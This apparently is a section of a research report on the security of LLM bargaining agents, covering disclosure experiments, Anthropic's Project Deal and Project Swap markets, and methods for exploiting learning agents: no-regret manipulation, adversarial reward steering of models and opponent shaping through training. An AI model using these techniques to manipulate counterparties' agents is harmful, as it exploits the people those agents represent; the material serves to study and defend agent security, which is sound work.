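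An agent that doesn't shade its offers benefits the market but leaves its principal worse off. The table compares four ways of behaving, with values and costs running from 0 to 100. The averages cover all pairs, including those with nothing to gain from trading.

| Behaviour | Possible gains realised | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid their true value and cost | 100% | 8.3 | 8.3 |
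| The buyer is truthful and the seller best-responds | 89% | 3.7 | 11.1 |
| Both play the equilibrium above | 84% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| The seller names one price and sticks to it | 75% | 4.2 | 8.3 |

A truthful buyer loses more than half of its gain once the seller learns that it is truthful, although their combined gain is still higher than in equilibrium. Overall efficiency is therefore a bad measure of whether an agent is secure. In the Stackelberg case, shown in the last row, a seller that can commit to a price earns more than in the auction's equilibrium, but the buyer loses more than the seller gains.

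### Agents that know each other's values

Erdogan and colleagues tested whether disclosure would remove the loss that private information causes. They used ten models, each of which dealt with copies of itself and was instructed to maximise its own gain. They kept the models and rules fixed and varied what the agents knew about each other.

One setting was a version of the split-the-difference auction with three buyers and three sellers. The software matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each matched pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask. Under coarse disclosure, the agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. Under full disclosure, they knew each buyer's exact value and each seller's exact cost. The table gives the percentage of possible gains the agents realised.

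| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

Every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash, nine of the ten, did worse with full disclosure. The bids and asks still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, in pairs that could have realised more than 99% of the gains. But sellers of every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers of all but one model bid further below their values, so many bids no longer reached the asks.

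These results are consistent with the theorem, under which private information makes some loss unavoidable but public information does not necessarily prevent it. If both sides know that the value is 80 and the cost is 40, every price in between is an equilibrium. A buyer who offers 45 and a seller who asks for 75 will not trade, and in this auction neither could revise its offer. A larger gain from trade leaves more room for such a mismatch. In markets where even the least profitable worthwhile trade offered a large gain, full disclosure reduced the number of trades for nine models. Where that gain was small, disclosure increased trading for several of them. This pattern is the opposite of the equilibrium under private information, in which the trades with small gains are lost.

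Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with each other, and all six pairs realised 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points less in the auction under full disclosure. Their confidence intervals cover variation between markets but not between repeated runs in the same market, so small differences between models deserve little weight. The drops of 30 points or more for Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 are much too large to dismiss for that reason.

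### Who benefits from knowing the other side's limit

When agents could exchange offers over several messages, disclosure often helped them to agree but made the deals more lopsided. In these tests one seller and one buyer bargained over a single good, and Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal at a price *p* by

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)<sup>2</sup>,

which is 1 for an even split of the gain and 0 if one side takes all of it. With six messages, Grok 4.7 agreed in 80% of negotiations when the agents knew only that some profitable price existed, and in all of them when they knew the exact figures. The average score of the deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

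When bargaining was limited to two messages, an offer and an answer, the agent that made the offer took most of the gain. GPT-5.1 sellers who moved first took 68.8% under coarse disclosure and 97.3% under full disclosure, while those who moved second took 27.4% and 0.4%. This is almost exactly the textbook result for a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Longer talks reduced the first mover's advantage for most models, but Grok 4.7 sellers who moved first still took 98.7% with six messages.

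The tests most relevant to security gave only one side the other's private figure, as a leak would. When sellers made the only offer, knowing the buyer's exact value raised the seller's gain for all ten models, compared with coarse disclosure. When buyers made the only offer, the same knowledge left the seller's gain unchanged or lower for nine of the ten, because a seller could only accept or refuse. In a separate auction test of four models, telling only the buyers the exact figures lowered the sellers' share of the gains in every case, and telling only the sellers raised it. A principal therefore loses most from a leaked reservation price when the counterparty also makes the final offer.

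Even an agent that never states its limit may reveal it by how it bargains. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave buyer agents budgets ranging from 20% below a product's wholesale cost to 20% above its retail price, and told them to get the lowest possible price and not to mention the budget unless necessary. Buyers with a high budget gave in sooner, while those with a low one got much larger discounts on the same products. A principal could exploit this by giving its agent a limit below the true one, but it would then lose some deals priced between the two limits.

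### When disclosure creates value

Disclosure helps when the main difficulty is finding a good deal rather than dividing the gain from it, as can happen when that gain is small. In one negotiation between Sonnet 5 agents, a good cost the seller 35 and was worth 41.4 to the buyer, so the gain from trade was only 6.4. The seller opened at 70 and the buyer at 32. In markets like this with a gain of at most 15, full disclosure raised the average bargaining score of each of the six mixed pairs of models, by between 7.7 and 77.7 points out of 100. In the same kind of market with a gain above 35, it lowered the score of every pair that included GPT-5.1.

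In that negotiation, the buyer also accepted a price of 55, far above what the item was worth to it, even though it had concluded in its private reasoning that it should reject the offer. Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing price in 13 of 180 negotiations without full disclosure, and software blocked all 13 attempts. In 11 of those cases, the model had concluded in its written reasoning that it should refuse. It made no such attempt in the 90 negotiations with full disclosure, so exact figures seem to have also helped it keep track of its own interests.

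In a third setting, two agents exchanged bundles of resources that they valued differently. With only two kinds of resource, knowing how the other side ranked them was usually enough to find a good exchange, and knowing the exact values mainly helped agents take a larger share. For example, in a market built to the experiment's specifications, agent A has four units of X and one of Y, and agent B has one of X and four of Y. A values each X at 45 and each Y at 55, while B values each X at 95 and each Y at 5.

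| Exchange | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| four X for four Y | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| one X for four Y | 175 | 75 | 250 |

If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain from the second exchange. From a ranking, A would learn only that B prefers X. The second exchange more than quadruples A's gain and destroys 150 units of value.

Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers both the other side's gain and the total gain. In markets where B had the better opportunity to extract, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 extractive counteroffers per negotiation with rankings and 1.50 with exact values. B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the possible total, and A's fell by 22.5 points.

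Weaker bargainers benefited from exact values even with two resources. Sonnet 5's realised gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6% and GPT-6 Luna's from 68.9% to 79.0%. With ten resources, finding a good exchange was hard for all ten models, and exact values improved results for nine of them. GPT-5.1, which had done worse with exact values with two resources, rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

Giving exact values to a mediator avoids much of the conflict. Erdogan and colleagues had a third copy of the model act as mediator and propose the exchange with the largest total gain, which each agent could then accept or refuse in private. With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum for all four models tested, while agents negotiating directly did better with rankings. With less information, the mediator did worse than direct negotiation because it could not ask questions. The mediator also has to be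 trustworthy, because it receives the true values that a counterparty would have to probe for.

### Hidden demand in a supply contract

Private information can also delay agreement. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller makes a product for 30 a unit and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two sides have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*, and get nothing if they fail.

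Buyers have a reason to claim that demand is low, and costly delay can make the claim credible. In Liang and Xu's benchmark equilibrium, when the seller makes the opening offer, a buyer with high demand accepts at once, while one with low demand counters and settles in the second round. Averaged over both orders of play, equilibrium bargainers need 1.25 rounds. In the main experiment, where models bargained with copies of themselves, the agents took 2.98 rounds. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus. That share fell to 66.2% once each extra round reduced the value of a deal, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium.

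That loss depends heavily on the assumed penalty for waiting. In some treatments each further round cut a party's payoff by 60%, yet a round between two LLM agents takes seconds. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses. Delay would matter much more for a firm whose offers need human approval between rounds.

The older models also agreed to losing contracts, even though agents had instructions to reject any contract with a negative profit. With the weakest model from each company, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the flagships. Bergemann and colleagues found far fewer losing deals in their price negotiations, perhaps because the arithmetic was easier.

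Suppose demand follows a bell curve with the high type's average of 80 and standard deviation of 10. A buyer that orders 80 units will sell only about 76 on average, because it can't sell more than it ordered when demand is high and has units left over when demand is low. At a price of 60, its expected revenue is about 4,560. An agent that multiplies 80 by 60 gets 4,800, so it would agree to pay 4,700 and lose about 140 on average. An instruction to avoid losses therefore protects an agent only if the agent can calculate its expected profit.

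### When one side has the better agent

Between December 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic ran two markets for its staff that show how much an agent's skill matters to the person it represents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the first, in which 69 employees each had $100 to spend and some belongings to sell. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then traded on Slack for a week without consulting anyone.

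Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was the real one, and people exchanged the goods afterward. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The comparison between the models comes from the mixed runs.

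Participants with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Across all 782 transactions, after accounting for both sides' models, an Opus seller got an estimated $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are roughly 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. In one extreme case, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 and Haiku sold it for $35. Opus asked for $60 and let several interested buyers bid it up, while Haiku asked for $40 and came down.

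Models were assigned at random, but the deals that went through were not a random sample, which weakens the transaction estimate. If Opus agents were also better at finding keen buyers, the estimate of their haggling skill would include that advantage. Whether the gain comes from finding buyers or from haggling hardly matters to the owner of the goods.

Anthropic found a different bottleneck in its second market, *Project Swap* (2026). The market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their principals, not because they traded badly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and agents traded the books for them after a short chat about what they liked to read. Participants also ranked ten books themselves. The agent put two books in the same order as its principal 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent may thus fail to get a good deal because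 it knows too little about its principal, even if no counterparty does anything to cause this.

### How far the advantage of a better model extends

Zhu and colleagues found a similar advantage in other price negotiations. They had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, bargain over cars, electronics and houses, with every model playing both buyer and seller against every other. The seller knew the wholesale cost and the buyer did not. When selling, GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. Within one family of models, bargaining results improved with size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

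The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's in these tests. Changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer moved it by up to 14.9. In Project Deal, the two effects were nearly equal. The results may differ because the seller in Zhu and colleagues' experiment had more information to use well or badly, but the products and models also differed.

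More capable models do not always win a larger share of the surplus. Liang and Xu found that capability mainly increased the total value of a deal, while the company that made the model better predicted who got that value. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers took 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, reached highly efficient deals but kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other companies' flagships. A firm that chose it as a seller for its general capability would therefore have given up an unusually large share of the surplus to those buyers.

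The evidence on how much instructions matter seems contradictory. In Anthropic's Project Deal, telling an agent to haggle hard had no statistically significant effect on how often it sold, or on prices after adjusting for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction. Anthropic reran each trading floor of Project Swap dozens of times and again found that the model made more difference than the instructions. But Liang and Xu cite a competition by Vaccaro and colleagues in which 286 people wrote the agents' instructions, and the strategy they chose was a central factor in the results of 182,812 negotiations. In Liang and Xu's own experiment, the patience that the instructions assigned to each side explained 90% of the variation in shares that the design could account for.

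Telling an agent to "negotiate hard" may change its tone without changing which offers it accepts. Telling it that it loses little by waiting gives it a reason to refuse an offer, and Liang and Xu also told the other side this. Competitors who design a whole strategy for a tournament presumably give their agents even more guidance. A principal therefore has some control over how well its agent bargains, though probably not through instructions about tone.

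### Is losing to a better bargainer a security failure?

There is a good case that being out-bargained is not a security failure. A Haiku user who paid $2.45 too much still got an item he wanted at a price he had authorised, and the seller's agent may not have lied or broken any rules. If every such result counted as a failure, no agent could be secure, because any agent might meet a better bargainer. The size of the failure would also depend on which benchmark was used. A firm that keeps losing money this way can buy a better model, just as it might hire a better negotiator.

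One argument for treating unequal bargaining skill as a security problem is scale. A human negotiator with a weakness handles a limited number of deals, while an agent may repeat the same weakness in thousands of conversations at once. Counterparties who can recognise the model have a reason to seek it out. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The two groups traded different items, so the difference overstates or understates the effect of skill by an unknown amount, but it suggests what a seller might gain by seeking out weaker buyers. The principal also loses the same amount of money whether the counterparty gets it through skilful haggling or a fake deadline.

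To tell a security failure from poor bargaining, it helps to check whether the loss grows as the counterparty gets to know the agent. An agent that does equally badly on the first deal and the hundredth has a quality problem, which an ordinary test will reveal. If it bargains sensibly with strangers but gives more away to a counterparty who has dealt with it many times, an adaptive counterparty can exploit the weakness, and an ordinary test will miss it. By this standard, the gap in Project Deal was mostly a quality problem, since Anthropic had not made the market especially adversarial and no agent had trained against another. The same goes for the 15,000 simulated negotiations run by the Yale economist Bergemann and his colleagues. GPT-OSS-120B's collapse against Wang and colleagues' practised counterparty was a security failure. An agent also has a security problem if anyone can find its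 reservation price with six honest offers.

Private information and unequal skill overlap, because counterparties can exploit a stable difference in skill once they can tell which model they face, even if they learn nothing else about it.

### Losses that nobody notices

Participants in Project Deal saw the results of all four runs before rating them, without knowing which model had represented them in each. They scored the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

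This evidence is weaker than it looks, because at least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, and a moderate preference could have gone undetected. The fairness scale may also have hidden unfair deals. If its two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, a person whose agent paid too much for some things and sold others too cheaply would have given ratings above and below 4, which cancel out in the average. The participants were colleagues trading second-hand goods with $100 from their employer, and had little reason to study prices.

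Still, it would have been surprising if they had noticed. A principal sees the price its agent agreed to, but not the price another agent would have got. Anthropic needed 782 transactions, many of them repeated sales of the same item, to detect a difference of about $2.50 with reasonable confidence. The average participant in the real run bought fewer than three items and sold fewer than three, which is too few deals to detect a difference that small.

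A principal can recognize a losing deal by comparing the price with its own cost or value, but this comparison doesn't show whether its agent got a poor share of the gains from trade. Satisfied customers and a lack of complaints are therefore no evidence that an agent is secure against poor shares, and competition won't necessarily drive out weak agents if their users are content with them. It is debatable how much this harms someone who is happy with a slightly overpriced bicycle, but a firm that loses 12% on every purchase this way would probably want to know.

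A firm could measure its agent's skill against ordinary opponents by replaying the same negotiations with a different model in the agent's place, as Anthropic did with the trading floors of Project Swap. To learn how much a patient counterparty could take, the firm would also have to let the opponent practise.

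## What happens when the agent also learns

A firm whose agent loses to a practised counterparty may want the agent to learn from its deals too. An agent that adjusted after each loss would presumably not accept 5 units out of 100 twenty times in a row. But learning also creates a weakness, because a counterparty that can influence the agent's results can influence what the agent learns.

In the splitting game, suppose A offers B a share of 31 in every round. B gains 1 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so if B learns from experience, it will come to accept, and A will earn 39 per deal. An agent with a fixed threshold of 50 would refuse until a profit-seeking A offered 50, and would then earn 20 per deal. The learner does worse because A is now the Stackelberg leader and B the follower.

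### Regret

Regret is the usual measure of how well a player has learned. It is the gap between what the player earned and what its best single fixed action would have earned. If the other side plays *a*<sub>*t*</sub> in round *t*, the player plays *b*<sub>*t*</sub>, and *u* is the player's payoff, then after *T* rounds

regret = max<sub>*b*</sub> Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *u*(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *b*) − Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *u*(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *b*<sub>*t*</sub>).

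A learning method has "no regret" if regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds *T* grows, whatever the other side does. Standard methods keep total regret at around √*T*. With payoffs between 0 and 1, regret is then on the order of 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds.

This property rules out persistent losing deals. B could have refused every offer and earned zero, so if B has no regret, its average surplus cannot stay below zero in the long run. The property does not rule out a poor share, because the formula holds A's moves fixed and so leaves out the better offers A might have made if B had refused. For example, when A always offers 31, accepting every time gives B zero regret, since no other action would have earned more against those offers.

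Many common methods favour whatever has done best so far. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, call these methods mean-based. Formally, a method is mean-based if, whenever an action's running total is behind another's by more than a small fraction γ of *T*, the method picks that action with probability at most γ. Multiplicative weights, which makes an action more likely the more it has earned, is a well-known example.

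### Manipulating a learner that has no regret

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, construct a game in which a player who plans ahead, called the optimiser, exploits any mean-based learner. The optimiser picks a row and the learner picks a column at the same time. Each cell lists the optimiser's payoff first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
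| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, but a learner who expects Down prefers Mid. Suppose the optimiser commits to playing Down with probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the optimiser gets −2. If *p* is one half or less, the optimiser gets 0 against Left and an average of 4*p* − 2, which is at most 0, against Right. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

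The optimiser can do much better against a mean-based learner by playing Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. The table shows the running total each column would have earned the learner. For simplicity, the learner always picks the column with the highest total, and ties do not matter.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | What the learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left, until its lead is gone |
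| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

The optimiser earns nothing in the first 550 rounds and 2 in each of the remaining 450, for a total of 900, or 0.9 a round. In Deng and colleagues' version, the prize of 0.1 for Left shrinks as the number of rounds grows, so Left loses its lead sooner and the optimiser's average approaches 1.

The learner earns 50 in the first half, loses it over the next 50 rounds, and earns zero after that. Its best fixed column would also have earned zero in total, so its regret is zero. Mid did so badly during the long run of Up that the learner did not play it for 450 rounds in which it would have earned 1 each time.

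The manipulation depends on timing. If the optimiser kept playing Down after round 1,000, Mid would have the agent's highest total payoff so far, and the optimiser would lose 2 a round. A counterparty using such a plan has to know roughly how the agent weighs its history and leave in time.

### Teaching a buyer to overpay

Braverman and colleagues apply the same idea to sales. A seller offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it is 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter, and 1 in the remaining quarter. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value and uses a mean-based method. Over 1,200 rounds, the seller earns about 300 by charging the best single price.

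Now suppose that the item is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 after that. When the buyer's value is 1/2, it gains 1/2 per purchase in the first half and loses 1/2 per purchase in the second. Its total gain from buying at this value stays positive until the end, so it keeps buying. When its value is 1/4, it gains 1/4 per purchase in the first half but loses 3/4 per purchase in the second, so it stops buying after round 800. The seller makes 200 sales between rounds 601 and 800 and another 200 after that, for a revenue of 400.

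With more possible bids and careful timing, the seller can get arbitrarily close to 600, the entire value of the items to the buyer. It does not need to know how often each value occurs. The buyer can limit the damage by changing how it learns:

| How the buyer learns | Most the seller can earn in 1,200 rounds |
|---|---|
| mean-based, with any bid allowed | nearly 600 |
| mean-based, but never bidding above its value | about 350 |
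| also without regret towards how it would have acted with a lower value | about 300 |

The figure of 350 comes from solving Braverman and colleagues' formula for this mix of values. Banning bids above value prevents most of the extra extraction here, but with other mixes the seller can still earn many times what the best single price would bring. The buyer in the last row would notice that it had stopped buying at round 800 when its value was 1/4, and that it would have done better to stop then when its value was 1/2 too.

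Competition among buyers does not necessarily help them, since *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the full-extraction result to several mean-based buyers. Real bidders may also be vulnerable. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of Bing advertising auctions in which most bidders' behavior was consistent with no-regret learning, although this does not show that they used mean-based methods.

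### Swap regret

A stricter measure looks separately at the rounds in which the player chose each action, and asks whether a different action would have been better in those rounds:

swap regret = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> max<sub>*b*′</sub> Σ<sub>*t*: *b*<sub>*t*</sub> = *b*</sub> [*u*(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *b*′) − *u*(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *b*)].

The learner in Deng and colleagues' game played Right in 450 rounds and would have earned 450 more by playing Mid instead. Its swap regret is therefore 450, or 0.45 per round over the whole game, even though its ordinary regret is zero.

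Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the optimiser cannot average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. The same cap holds for any no-regret learner that has only two actions or is playing a constant-sum game. They also prove that an optimiser can guarantee itself an average arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner that has no dominated actions.

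So the benefit of low swap regret depends on the counterparty's Stackelberg value. In the game above, that value is 0, so the protection is valuable. In the splitting game, A's Stackelberg value is 40, the entire gain from the deal, so a B with no swap regret can still end up accepting 31 forever.

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) shows another advantage of low swap regret. It defines a learning method as Pareto-optimal if no other method does at least as well against every possible optimiser and clearly better against some. Every method with no swap regret meets this standard, but multiplicative weights does not. Many methods can be Pareto-optimal without any being best, because one may do better against stubborn counterparties and another against cooperative ones.

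A counterparty may also need many rounds to work out which strategy to commit to. In one game in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), the number of rounds needed to find the Stackelberg strategy grows exponentially with the number of actions if the learner is mean-based, but only polynomially if it has no swap regret. A mean-based learner weighs its whole history, so it is presumably slow to show how it would respond to a change in the counterparty's strategy.

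A good simulator of the learner can remove this obstacle. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an accurate simulator reduces the number of interactions needed from exponential to polynomial in a large class of games. A rented copy of the agent's underlying model would be an incomplete simulator because it lacks the record of deals that determines what the agent has learned.

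A counterparty that relies on a prediction of the learner's payoffs takes a risk if the prediction is inaccurate. Handina and colleagues show that, in general, no method can guarantee both nearly the Stackelberg value when the prediction is accurate and no regret when it is wrong. A counterparty facing several learners at once may also earn less than its Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners.

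### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012) that, when the game repeats, one player can force a fixed relation between the two average payoffs. Suppose that X cooperates with these probabilities, depending on the previous round:

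| Previous round | Probability that X cooperates |
|---|---|
| both cooperated | 11/13 |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 1/2 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 7/26 |
| both defected | 0 |

Whatever Y does, the long-run averages then satisfy

*s*<sub>X</sub> − 1 = 3(*s*<sub>Y</sub> − 1),

so X gains three times as much as Y over mutual defection. If Y always defects, both end up with 1. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, which gives X an average of 41/11 ≈ 3.73 and Y an average of 21/11 ≈ 1.91.

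Y's payoff rises as it cooperates more, so a Y that keeps adjusting towards higher payoffs ends up cooperating fully with a partner that often defects. X doesn't have to lie or respond to Y's learning. Press and Dyson point out that Y can do better only by recognising what X is doing and refusing to go along with it, which turns the game into ultimatum bargaining. Refusing lowers Y's payoff by 0.91 a round and X's by 2.73. Whether refusing benefits Y in the long run depends on whether X can also change its strategy and on how long Y can keep refusing.

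### What language models learn from past deals

An LLM agent can learn from earlier deals in two ways. Its prompt may include a record of them, which changes its behaviour but not its weights, or its developer may train it further on them. The theory above assumes a learner with low regret, which LLMs do not always have.

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested several models that learned from context, including GPT-4. Regret per round shrank over time in most cases, including repeated games between models, but GPT-4 failed in some simple cases. The models saw what every action would have earned, while a trading agent sees only the result of the action it took. The models are also old, so the results are weak evidence of how current agents would score.

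Park and colleagues' explanation for the successes is more relevant to security. They show that, under certain assumptions about the human decisions in the training data, a trained model behaves like follow-the-perturbed-leader, a method that adds random noise to each action's total past payoff and picks the action with the highest result. Braverman and colleagues list this method as mean-based. If the explanation is right, a model that learns well from its history may learn in a way that a patient seller can exploit.

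Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, steered models' choices by controlling only their rewards. A model chose between two planets 100 times and learned after each choice whether it had found gold. The researchers recorded its choices, trained a small neural network to predict them, then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against that network. The adversary tried to get the model to choose planet X by deciding when each planet would give gold. It had to assign 25 rewards to each planet, so neither was better overall.

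| Model | Chose X before (%) | Chose X with the adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 | 68 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38 | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 57 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62 | 95 |

The adversary rewarded planet X heavily at the start. Once the model was mostly choosing X, the adversary used up the other planet's rewards in rounds when the model was unlikely to choose it. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were easy to steer because they rarely switched after an unrewarded choice, and did so much less often than people. A marketplace that controls what all its sellers offer could do something similar to a buyer's agent, but a single supplier could not because it controls only its own prices.

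The same method worked less well when the adversary had to take money from the model. In each of ten rounds of a trust game, the model received 20 units and decided how much to invest with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary chose how much to return. The adversary earned 377 units against GPT-3.5, compared with 273 against human players. It earned less than its opponent when playing Gemini 1.5 (205 to 224), GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 protected themselves by investing little, but they also invested little with a partner trained to equalize both sides' earnings, so they missed most of the gain from cooperating.

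### Shaping an agent through its training

If a developer trains an agent on the deals it makes, a counterparty can try to influence that training, which researchers call opponent shaping. Earlier methods did not work with LLMs, so *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduces one that does. In the experiments, both players were copies of Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights, and they chose between two actions without exchanging messages.

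The players met in blocks of five games, each lasting 20 rounds. The opponent saw only the previous round and updated its weights after every game, treating the shaper as a fixed part of its surroundings. The shaper also saw how often each outcome had occurred so far in the block, and it updated only at the end of the block. Its training therefore rewarded early moves that made the opponent more profitable to play against later. The table gives average payoffs per round.

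| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper did better than any extortion strategy could. An extortioner leaves its victim with at least the payoff from mutual defection, but this opponent earned 0.10 when always defecting would have guaranteed it 1, so its regret was at least 0.9 a round. The result for matching pennies is just as far from what theory predicts for a no-regret learner, which cannot stay below its security level in a zero-sum game (zero here). The opponent's standard training method evidently gives no such protection against a shaper.

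Extra memory alone did not explain the effect, since an ordinary learner given a summary of the current game could not shape its opponent. The shaper had no access to the opponent's weights or training method, but it needed many rounds of play. The two models played 100,000 to 150,000 rounds if each of the 200 to 300 training steps covered one block in all five parallel copies of the game.

A supplier could hardly shape a large commercial model this way, because its deals would make up a tiny part of the training data. An agent that a firm retrains every night on a few hundred deals with the same suppliers would be a more realistic target. It is still unclear whether the results carry over to larger models or to bargaining in words.

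Shaping can also help the opponent. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they cooperate but can settle for a smaller, safe prize. Ordinary learners usually took the safe prize when playing each other. When paired with a shaper, they cooperated, and both players earned about three times as much.

### Predicting the other side

Refusing to learn is not a good solution either. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that in their two negotiation games, any fixed policy earns at most 1/*M* of what it could have earned against some opponent, where *M* is the number of messages the agent can send.

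To see where this bound comes from, suppose there are 1,000 possible messages and the opponent gives in completely to one of them and refuses all others. A fixed policy must send at least one message with a probability of 1/1,000 or less, and that may be the one the opponent gives in to. Such an opponent is contrived, and the theorem concerns missed gains rather than losses. Still, it shows that preparation cannot replace learning about the actual counterparty.

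Models do not necessarily learn this from a transcript. Liu and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate 20 times over an item that cost the seller 43 and was worth up to 63 to the buyer. Each could see all the earlier negotiations. Across 49 pairs of instructions, the agents mostly did about as well in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

The proposed remedy adds a separate prediction step. Before each move, the agent drafts five strategies. A second model imitates the opponent based on past negotiations. The agent tests each strategy by playing out the rest of the conversation against this imitation, then uses the one that earned the most. This improved results for all the models tested, though the gain for a Qwen3 seller was more than six times that for a Claude Sonnet 4 seller. Giving a model more time to think helped less and sometimes made results worse.

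The method borrows from smooth fictitious play, in which a player responds, with a little randomness, to the average of the opponent's past behaviour. Liu and colleagues note that smooth fictitious play has no regret and is equivalent to follow-the-perturbed-leader. It is therefore mean-based, so a counterparty could in principle behave generously for a while and then exploit the good average it has built up.

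The method's error bound points to the same risk. The agent could lose as much as the sum of its prediction errors over the opponent's turns. If the opponent has five turns and the imitation is off by 10% at each, the bound allows a loss of half the maximum payoff. The method beat opponents that adapted in three other ways, but none of them had practised misleading the imitation. A counterparty could also use the method to plan its own moves against the agent.

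### When reasoning agents settle into equilibrium

There are conditions under which learning on both sides leads to stable play. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, considers agents that guess the other side's strategy from the history of play, choose the best reply to that guess, and update as the game continues. If everyone does this, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game, without any special training. The main assumptions are demanding:

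- The game repeats indefinitely, and everyone sees all past actions.
- Each agent chooses from a finite list of strategies that the other side might be using, and the true one is on the list.
- The history eventually reveals the true strategy, or at least one that calls for the same reply.
- The game is not one like rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium requires players to randomise.
- Every player reasons this way and carries out the plan it has chosen.

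Kang tested this with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five simple games. After about 190 rounds, agents that predicted the other's next move and then replied to it were playing in line with some equilibrium 100% of the time, as were agents that followed the full procedure. The model without explicit reasoning did too in four games, but scored 0% in the fifth, where a seller chooses a product's quality and a buyer decides whether to buy it.

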